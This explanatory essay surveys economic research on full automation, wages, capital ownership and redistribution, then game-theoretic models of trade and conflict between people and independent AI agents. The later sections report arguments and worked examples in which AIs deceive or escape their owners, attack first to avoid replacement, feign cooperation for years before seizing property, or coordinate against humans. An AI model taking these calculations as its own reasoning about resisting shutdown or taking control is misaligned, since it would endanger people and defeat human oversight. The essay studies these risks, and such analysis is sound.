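### Restrepo's model: pay tied to computing costs

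*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. He suggests that supplementary work includes the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

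Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because otherwise a limited number of people would hold back everything else. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it too cheaply to justify using a computer. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H).

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace her, which equals the c/k ceiling discussed earlier.

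Suppose A is 1 and it would take 100 units of computing to replace all workers. When the economy has 100 units of computing, workers earn 100 in total, which is half of all income. When it has 9,900 units, they still earn 100, but that is only 1 percent of income. As computing keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero while pay stays the same.

The example of Ana the baker and Ben the fisherman can show why trade does not prevent this. If there were thousands of copies of Ana, some would bake and some would fish. A fish would then trade for 2 loaves, because a copy gives up baking 2 loaves to catch one fish. Ben's 3 fish an hour would be worth 6 loaves, twice what he could bake himself. He would gain from trading with the copies, but his income would stay at 6 loaves an hour no matter how many more copies there were. If the copies crowded the river, he might catch fewer than 3 fish an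 hour.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn more. This argument fails if the zone needs land or energy, because its workers would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, but people who own no land could still be worse off.

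The result also concerns workers as a group. A translator and a plumber could fare very differently, and so could the same translator in different years. If a shortage of computing power holds back automation, wages adjust gradually. If the obstacle is a missing algorithm, people who do the last unautomated tasks may earn a large premium until somebody finds the algorithm, then lose it suddenly.

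Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding in *Discussion*, find the benefits to workers much less certain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computing, and they point out that workers might not gain when today's partial automation becomes full automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would still be paid what they add to output if the owners of AI became powerful enough to change the rules. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also limit growth, even if AI did all the work.

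Thompson and colleagues also question how fast computing power will grow. Microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. But by their own figures, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Slower progress in chips may therefore delay Restrepo's outcome without preventing it.

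His numbers suggest that computing would be scarce at the start of the transition. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and he puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ (a 2023 figure), or the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough, because AI does not need to imitate a whole brain to do a job, but it is consistent with AI companies being unable to get enough chips.

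When Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research, output grows faster than computing power, at a rate of g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 20 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 percent. He finds no singularity of the kind Roodman's curve predicts, partly because he takes the growth of computing as given, which leaves out the loop in which a richer economy builds more computers.

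### Who would own the machines

If most income comes from machines, people's living standards depend on who owns the machines. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to concentrate, because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital raised wages and lowered the returns to its owners, but they expect AI to end this pattern.

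The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably above 0.9 for shares in listed companies, since the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the shares that households hold and the poorest half own 1 percent. If all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now.

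Poorer families might also own capital that is not useful for automated production. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually the homes they live in, and a modest house in Kansas City is of no use to a robot factory. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be used for solar panels.

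Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. One saves all of its income, while the other spends half. The first family is about ten times as rich as the second after 50 years, and about a hundred times as rich after a century. The second family's wealth still grows about elevenfold every 50 years, so its disempowerment is relative, not absolute. But a family that spent its whole fortune would have no wages to build another, whereas until now almost everyone has started adult life with some labour to sell.

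Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, because their workers became far more productive once they had modern equipment. Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 paper in which Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this form of catch-up would end if machines could replace workers. Foreign companies built factories in China partly because millions of people there could work in them, but a company with robots would not need to build where the workers are.

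In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. He argues that labour's share would approach zero only if machines replaced labour perfectly or if capital grew forever. Capital grows only while investors find another machine worth buying. Fast progress makes old machines obsolete, and AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year. If investors also want a 3 percent return for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33 percent of its price a year.

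His point matters in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2. Suppose a machine costs 1 unit of output. One more machine adds 0.5 units a year at first, 0.33 once there are ten per worker, and never less than 0.25. Investors who need a 33 percent annual return stop at about ten machines per worker, which leaves labour with 24 percent of income. Investors who need only 20 percent never stop, and labour's share falls towards zero. Technical progress could also double what every machine adds, and then even the first group would keep investing.

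Albrecht is right that the extreme outcome needs more assumptions than an elasticity above 1. But with labour's share at 24 percent, three quarters of income would still go to whoever owned the machines, so much of Trammell and Patel's worry about inequality still applies.

Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but says several of those assumptions are unstated. People would have to remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions about it in a world of much smarter AIs, and keep property that someone more powerful might want. If AIs could own capital themselves, he expects they would get the best returns, and compounding would then work against human families in general. He does not mind if other people own galaxies, as long as he has plenty and their wealth does not give them power over him.

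### A smaller share with higher pay

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share has usually been good for wages. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour, so a smaller share of a much larger output can mean higher pay. But if the share keeps falling towards zero, wages must eventually fall too. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the share at which wages are highest, which lies between these extremes, depends only on the amount of capital per hour of labour.

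They then estimate this share for the United States and eleven other rich countries and find that labour's actual share is above it in all twelve. They estimate that when labour's share in the United States falls by 1 percent (say from 60 to 59.4 percent of income), the average wage rises by 2.4 percent. By this estimate, the decline in labour's share accounted for about 16 percent of American wage growth from 1954 to 2019. In the other countries, labour's share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021, which they think held wages back.

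The general point is sound, but the estimates depend on the units in which one measures capital. When the elasticity is 1, Autor and Kausik's formula for the wage becomes

w = A × λ × k¹⁻ᵞ, with γ = λ,

where λ is labour's share, k is capital per hour of labour and A is overall productivity. With $200 of capital per hour, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the wage by 42 percent. If one counts the same capital in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and the same change lowers the wage by 29 percent. Nobody's pay can depend on whether an economist counts in dollars or thousands of dollars. The problem arises because Autor and Kausik hold A fixed while λ changes, which amounts to an assumption about how good machines are at the tasks they take over. That is the very thing one would need to know about AI.

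Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, and they warn that if labour's share falls because companies have gained market power, wages will probably fall too. They also warn that workers who own little capital may lose political influence even if their pay rises.

Some workers can also lose heavily while the average rises. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three kinds of worker. Wages fall with the price of AI for workers it can replace, such as translators and customer service staff, even as total output grows. Pay rises in line with output for doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but does not replace, and faster than output for the engineers and researchers who build AI. Under full automation, though, AI could also do the work of the doctors and engineers, so they would lose the protection they have in this model.

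### Goods that people value because people make them

Full automation may be impossible if buyers want a person to do the work. On Patel's podcast, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. Bidders who believed that only one copy existed offered much more for a print by a human artist than for one by AI. Bidders who were told that there were 500 copies offered much less for the human artist's print, but the number of copies did not affect bids for the AI print. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers wanted a connection with the artist.

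Imas thinks this preference for human involvement could keep people in many ordinary jobs, unlike horses, whose owners only wanted the hauling done. A patient might want a doctor to explain the diagnosis and offer support, even if AI had done everything else. But he says economists have hardly any data on how much extra people would pay for this, or in how many jobs.

The effect on labour's share could be enormous in theory. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

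u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ).

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made goods, such as concerts. The preference for human-made goods is mild, because they can add at most 1 unit of satisfaction, compared with 10 from machine-made goods. If each person has 1 unit of human-made goods, labour's share of spending is 9 percent with 1 unit of machine-made goods per person, 52 percent with 5 and 99 percent with 10. At 10 units, machine-made goods are so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, so people spend nearly all their money on human-made goods.

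Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as a single kind of output. If making more machines required human labour, a shortage of workers would slow the growth in the number of machines. In Trammell's example, machines can make more machines without human labour while the supply of people stays fixed, which makes people's work so valuable.

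Trammell nevertheless doubts that labour's share will stay high. One reason is that things other than people will also remain scarce. There are only so many natural beaches, and companies can limit the supply of patented goods. People also compete for some things without limit, as when both sides in a lawsuit or a war spend more to get ahead of each other. And some people would never run out of uses for machines, such as extending their lives or giving to charity.

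Another reason is time, because a concert takes up an evening. If machines offered much better entertainment, many people would not go even if the concert were free. Trammell compares this with people who prefer a driverless taxi and would not choose an ordinary one at any price.

Trammell also expects machines to produce new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as companies introduced new drinks. Trammell cites a study by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend more of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to make. Labour's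 share of income has still fallen, because technology kept creating new uses for capital.

The Mongolian example is persuasive about singers, but inventors have not always found new uses for a good fast enough to offset its falling price. In the podcast, Patel gives the example of computing, citing work by the economist Chad Jones, who found that the share of the economy spent on it has been decreasing, although the number of transistors has risen at least a trillionfold. Trammell himself says in the podcast that it "could go either way". Even if labour kept a large share of income, a few famous performers might receive most of it.

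### What redistribution would have to achieve

Redistribution could aim to keep either people's incomes or their share of total income from falling, and the two aims can require very different tax rates. For example, an economy might have 100 units of income, 60 of them wages. If AI takes over all the work and output rises to only 120, replacing the lost wages requires a 50 percent tax on all income. If output rises to 1,000, a 6 percent tax is enough. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort, if governments could enforce it. But giving people their old 60 percent share would require a 60 percent tax at either level of output.

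Jackson and Kanik find a similar difference in their model. As AI gets better, the tax needed to keep replaced workers at their old standard of living rises at first and later falls, but a tax that shared the gains equally would have to keep rising.

The early years of automation could be the hardest, because workers may lose income before output has grown much. Jackson and Kanik find that if one company had a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits could not at first cover workers' losses, and governments would also have to tax the workers who gained. Slow job losses may also attract less help than sudden ones. Imas gives the example of American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared over about twenty years from 1920. They found other work, but it generally paid less, and there was no sudden crisis to push politicians to act.

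Once wages are a small part of income, redistribution has to be funded from other sources. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect physical capital such as computers and robots to become the main bottleneck and receive nearly all income. They conclude that redistribution can reduce inequality only if it includes the income from that capital. A tax on land and other natural resources would not be enough, since it cannot raise more than those resources earn, currently about 5 percent of income.

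Growiec and colleagues favour either a universal basic income paid for by taxes on capital, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines. A basic income depends on governments continuing to pay it. Basic capital gives people property of their own, but some would sell or spend it and have no wages to rebuild it with. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend it.

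Albrecht argues that if capital is taxed, savers who insist on a certain return will invest less. If they want 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax means that machines must earn 10 percent before tax. Fewer machines would then be worth buying, and people who still worked alongside them would earn less. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it matters less when few do, especially if the government pays out the revenue. Trammell and Patel agree that a capital tax would slow growth, and by more than it does today. A consumption tax would discourage saving less than a capital tax would, but it would not change who owns capital and holds the power that comes with it.

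Investors could also move their money abroad more quickly. If capital earns 5 percent a year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new investment in one of them takes about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that this takes one year if capital earns 100 percent a year. They therefore think a tax high enough to limit inequality would need international agreement, but a country that stayed out could then attract enough capital to outgrow all the others.

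National taxes would do little for countries that own few of the machines. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country would be the same whether the profits went to foreigners or to AIs acting for themselves. Its people could no longer catch up by offering cheaper labour. They would need shares in foreign companies or regular payments from foreign governments. Voters in those foreign countries have so far been willing to give only a small part of their income to people abroad.

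## Models of trade between people and independent AI agents

Plans for redistribution assume that people decide what happens to the income from machines. Barnett expects AIs to have preferences of their own, and such an AI could refuse to hand over that income. It would then have to choose between trading with people and taking what they own.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that an AI with no legal way to pursue its goals has a reason to deceive its owners or escape from them. He wants the law to let AIs own property and sell their work, so that peaceful trade becomes a better choice than deception or escape. Other writers have worked out the incentives in more detail, and some appeal to the older claim that trade makes war less likely.

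### Does trade prevent war?

War kills customers and cuts off suppliers, so countries that trade a lot should have more reason to avoid it. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992 and found that pairs that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Katherine Barbieri, who co-wrote that review, had found in 1996 that closer trading partners had more disputes between 1870 and 1938.

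The First World War is a common counterexample to the claim that trade prevents war. Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable in a world of trade and credit. Four years later, Germany was at war with Britain, its largest export customer. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) reply in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the crisis began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which depended on one another economically much less than the western powers did, and that alliances then pulled in the rest. This explains where the war started, but trade did not keep Britain and Germany out of it. Dale Copeland (1996) argues that leaders care about the trade they expect in future, and that German leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials. If he is right, even very profitable trade does little to prevent war once one side expects the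 trade to end.

Reverse causation is also a problem for the statistics, because countries trade less with neighbours they expect to fight. In *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated the effects in both directions together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) answered in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that large countries and close neighbours both trade more and fight more. Once they accounted for size and distance, they again found that trade reduced conflict. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it depends on statistical choices that experts disagree about.

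Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem by running an experiment. Before the 2015 Israeli election, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade for several weeks. These voters became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. This is good evidence that a financial stake can change attitudes, though voting is very different from deciding to go to war.

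Two other studies suggest that whether trade prevents conflict depends on the kind of trade. Jha (2013) found that Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other towns. Muslims in these ports had connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could not easily copy or seize. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with other countries, since each could then do without the other. Both results are discouraging for people who hope to trade with AIs, because an AI may be able to copy what people do or get it elsewhere.

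### From one fight to many trades

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, start with AIs of roughly human ability that have goals of their own and can anticipate what people will do. The law treats such an AI as its maker's property. If the AI's goals overlap with its maker's by 40 percent, the maker will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee the attack have a reason to act before the AI does. Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers in their payoff table, and mainly the order of those numbers matters.

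| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

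Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with the right payoffs. Suppose people keep the AIs running and make them work, which gives people 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AIs 1,000 would leave people with only 2,999. People would then rather leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would attack. Salib and Goldstein add that people lose whatever such a right gives to AIs, so AIs would expect people to revoke it eventually.

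A contract not to fight would not work, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. AIs would also need the right to own property, so that they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them. In the model, each trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

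This calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. More trades can make up for discounting only up to a point, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would in general just mean that more trades were needed. If each side values the next trade at 99 percent of the current one, even an endless series is worth only 300, far short of 5,000. To exceed 5,000, the discount factor, the value of the next trade as a fraction of this one, has to be above 0.9994. That would be very demanding if the two sides traded once a year, but if they traded every day, they would only need to value a trade a year from now at about 80 percent of one today. The result therefore depends on how much the two sides trade compared with what an attacker could take.

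Peace also depends on trust. Even with contracts, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. An AI that values long-run trade at 6,000 should choose trade over attack only if it thinks people are more than 50 percent likely to keep the peace. If it values trade at 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. The legal rights make peace possible, and a large volume of trade makes it robust, but mutual attack remains a stable outcome.

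Salib and Goldstein concede that very powerful AIs might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They also concede that their model requires trade to have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack instead of making it. Expecting this, each would then plan to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. An AI that could predict when human work would stop being useful might reason this way. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their abilities private. Enforcing these restrictions could be difficult once AIs owned computers.

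Whether human work stays useful to AIs depends partly on which resource is scarcest for them. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live and the AI can save its own computing power for finding primes. If energy is scarcest, keeping people alive uses energy the AI needs. It could do the work itself with less energy, so it would have an incentive to take over the power supply and let people starve. Even if chips are scarcest, cheap AI would limit what people could earn, as in the wage models.

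### Restraining an AI that nobody can punish

Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would restrain an AI that is much stronger than any government and does not care about people. (This is the University of Mississippi economist, not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's model.) In his example, the AI wants zinc, which people own. As long as people are able and willing to punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. He then assumes this deterrent is gone and offers three other protections.

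One protection for people is the ability to escape to a rival AI. If several equally strong AIs control different areas, an AI that takes everything from its people will drive them into another's territory, so it has a reason to take less. This protection fails if the AIs cooperate to stop people leaving, as serfdom stopped Russian peasants from leaving their landowners.

If people cannot leave, a ruler's interest in its subjects' output may still protect them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, while one who stays takes less each year so that people keep producing. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year from people who have stopped trying, and T what it could collect every year as a moderate tax. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers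 to tax if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then taxes if its discount factor is at least two thirds. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth only 80 and taking everything is worth 110. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they do not grow old. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers favour, could make a powerful one more destructive. But an AI that expected a newer model to replace it next month might be very impatient.

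The last protection is trade on credit, for the case where an AI has only one chance to take anything. People can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, for example by leaving zinc in the ground, so that there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's study of west central Africa before colonial rule, where villagers kept little in stock and armed traders paid them in advance for goods to be delivered later. The AI pays if the discounted value of the later delivery is greater than what it would get by ignoring people. But the villagers' method worked partly because the traders moved on, and an AI that could watch people all day might force them to work.

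Thompson concludes that the AI would take everything only if punishment, escape and patience all failed to restrain it. Some outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe are still terrible. He accepts that the AI might enslave people, and says that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for them to the extent that this raised their output. An owner's interest in output can give enslaved people very little protection, as it did on American cotton plantations.

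His formula also assumes that s is smaller than T, which means the AI gets less zinc in later years if it takes everything now. That is reasonable if only people can run the mines. But suppose the AI seizes the mines, puts in its own machines and gets 50 a year from them. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizure is worth 550, compared with 400 from taxing. The AI's patience then no longer protects people, because a patient AI also cares more about the mines' future output. So the AI must also lose something by doing without people, a condition Thompson puts in a footnote about comparative advantage.

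### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, tries to make his argument without that condition. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded. He supposes that people eventually do no useful work and live off what they own. He argues that AIs would still respect people's property because each AI would worry that it might be the next to lose its own.

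Assadi uses Alaska as an example. Its property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, take everything and easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody anywhere would feel safe owning anything afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He also cites Soviet Russia, which nationalised industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures did not cause all of this.

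The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could take the property of people who produced nothing without making AIs that still did useful work feel unsafe. Assadi answered that each AI would expect newer models to make it obsolete one day, so it would not want a rule that the useless lose everything. He added that if AIs could stay useful through constant upgrades, perhaps people could too. Filan replied that engineers can inspect and change an AI much more easily than a brain, which seems right, at least for people who are not digital.

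History offers some support for both sides. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not collect a debt from someone in prison. The damage spread, as Assadi would predict, but it did so because the victims owed money to other people. By contrast, English landowners took customary rights from the poor during enclosure without making their own estates less secure. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African ruler present. They respected one another's claims and ignored everyone else's. Owners can feel quite safe while others lose everything if the two groups are clearly distinguished and few debts or contracts connect them.

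This suggests that people would be safer if their property were thoroughly mixed with AIs' property, for instance through shares in the same companies. It also explains why Assadi cares so much about the speed of change. If AI improves gradually, AIs will spend years working in human companies under human law. He thinks the danger is greatest if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society, which he compares to what happened in Tasmania.

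Assadi also thinks that paying AIs would encourage companies to make them safe. A company could recover its training costs only if the AI chose to repay them, so it would try hard to build AIs that wanted to. But the same rule would give companies a reason to oppose these rights, or to build AIs that did not qualify for them.

### What an AI would gain by seizing property

An example with invented numbers combines these arguments. An AI earns 2 units a year by trading with people. It values each year at 0.9 times the year before, so endless trade is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. It could instead try to seize human property worth 30. With a 60 percent chance of success and a cost of 5, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 30 − 5, or 13, so the AI trades. With a 99 percent chance and no cost, it is worth 29.7, so the AI attacks. The table also shows results under other assumptions. In its last row, the AI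 earns 3 a year from the seized property without people, which is how the property could be worth 30.

| Assumption | Value of trading | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of success, cost of 5 | 20 | 13 |
| The same, but the AI's owner keeps all it earns | 0 | 13 |
| 99% chance, no cost | 20 | 29.7 |
| 99% chance, and the AI's own property loses 10 in value | 20 | 19.7 |
| 99% chance, no cost, discount factor of 0.95 | 40 | 29.7 |
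| The same, with seized property that earns 3 a year | 40 | 59.4 |

The second row shows the strongest case for giving AIs rights. An AI that can keep nothing gains nothing from peace, so even a risky attack looks attractive. The fourth row shows Assadi's argument. The AI loses 10 because other AIs no longer trust property rights, which in this example is just enough to deter an attack. The fifth row shows Thompson's point about patience, and the last row shows why patience stops helping if the AI can use the property better than its owners could.

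If the loss from fighting stays at 5, the AI attacks once its chance of success is above 83 percent. So in this example, peace depends on the AI being unsure of winning, losing something by fighting, or getting more from people than from their property. Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing the loss with a "dead hand" system that would destroy things AIs value if they took over. Such a system could also go off by mistake.

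The AI may also become stronger. Suppose an attack today would have a 60 percent chance of success, but the AI expects a 99 percent chance, at no cost, in five years. Five years of trade followed by an attack is worth 25.7 (8.2 from the trade and 17.5 from the attack), while trading forever is worth 20, so the AI would trade honestly for five years and then attack. People who watched it during those years would see a reliable partner. If they guessed its plan, they would have a reason to attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger, which scholars of war call the Thucydides trap, and argue that the gains from trade avoid it, but in this example those gains are too small to do so.

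### Ants and other poor trading partners

*We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), by Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, responds to the common claim that a superintelligent AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Grace points out that ants could clean places we can't reach, drive away other insects and leave our kitchens in exchange for food. She concludes that we don't make these deals mainly because we can't talk to ants. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist.

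Her argument refutes the claim that weak creatures have nothing to offer, but being able to communicate may not be enough for trade. People could direct horses well enough to work with them for thousands of years, but still replaced them when engines became cheaper. If a tiny pipe-cleaning robot cost less than the ants' food, we might not hire ants even if we could talk to them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest version of this objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect training to give a superintelligent AI strange goals that nobody chose. They argue that living people would almost never be the most efficient way to achieve those goals, whatever they were, because the AI could build something better from the same materials and energy. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade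 while both exist, but not that the stronger side gains more by trading with its partner than by replacing it.

One reply is that people have property to trade as well as labor. An AI that wants land could buy it, which might take fewer resources than a war. Salib and Goldstein accept this but note that it works only until the AI has bought what it wants. People who leased their land instead of selling it would keep an income, though the AI would then pay rent every year for something it could take. Another reply is that AIs might want human work for its own sake. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain tasks. People might then be safe even if they were inefficient, but their safety would depend on what the AIs happened to value rather than on the market.

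Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But such an AI has little reason to accept their money unless people still own something it wants and could not more easily take than buy.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI far beyond human ability, while Salib and Goldstein mostly describe one near human level. Both could be right at different times. Legal trade might well prevent a conflict while a war could still hurt AIs and they still needed people to build power stations and repair machines. The five-year wait illustration shows why peace during that period would not guarantee peace afterwards.

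### Could AIs act together against people?

Rivalry between AIs protects people in both Thompson's account and Assadi's. Thompson's account has people fleeing to a rival AI, while Assadi's relies on the AIs' fear of one another. People lose this protection if the AIs can act as one. Salib and Goldstein think this is plausible for the first human-level AI, because millions of copies with identical goals might behave like a single decision-maker.

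Assadi doubts that different AIs would coordinate so well. He cites two obstacles that economists find even among perfectly rational parties. Each side may hide its true strength, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises. Some writers expect AIs to solve these problems by showing one another their code, but AIs cannot fully understand their own neural networks, let alone each other's. AIs might instead jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. These are good reasons to expect some coordination failures, but they are less reassuring if excluding people takes only a simple agreement, like the one European governments made in Berlin.

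Well-organised parties do not always rob less organised ones. Assadi observes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and the man is still safe. But police whom Amazon does not control also protect him. People would need similar protection from AIs, and that protection would depend on the AIs themselves if they did most of the work of courts and police.

If a single AI quickly became far more capable than everyone else, it would have no rivals to fear. Assadi thinks this could happen if AIs improved their own software in a rapid feedback loop. He personally estimates the chance at 5 to 10 percent. His evidence, which is weak, is that research effort has produced diminishing returns in many fields, and that AI has so far also needed more chips and data, which could not grow as fast as software in such a loop. If his estimate is too low, his case for property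 rights is much weaker.

Assadi argues that if change is slower, AIs uniting against people is only one of many possible alliances, and that groups containing both might be more natural. Denying AIs any rights would make them more likely to unite against people, because they would all have the same grievance. He cites Haiti, where formerly enslaved people won independence and their leader, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. An AI would have such a grievance only if it wanted something for itself, so developers who could reliably build AIs that want nothing for themselves would have less need to give them property.

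## Whether competition can reduce human influence

Salib, Goldstein and Assadi consider AIs that might seize what people own, but Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose influence even if no AI tried to take it. In what they call gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and consumers keep choosing AI over people because it is cheaper or better, until people have little say in how society runs.

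### Losing influence without a takeover

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors think it may matter even more that institutions need people. A coffee company needs farmers, drivers and baristas, who then have wages to spend on coffee. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Beliefs and customs also need living people to pass them on, so a religion that required all its followers to starve would not last long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

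AI could end institutions' dependence on people through ordinary competition. Suppose that one insurer has managers review every large claim, while its rival lets AI settle claims in seconds and charges less. Customers move to the rival, and the first insurer has to copy it or shrink. Human influence falls even though nobody involved wants to reduce it. Companies may also stop training people for jobs that they expect AI to do soon, which leaves fewer people able to do them. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, and some officials will like the idea of AI police that never refuse an order. Many people may prefer endlessly patient AI companions to human ones.

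Once institutions need people less, people's deliberate controls over them weaken too. Strikes lose their force, and consumers have less effect on what companies make as their share of all spending shrinks. People might still vote, but their representatives could depend on AI to write, explain and carry out the laws.

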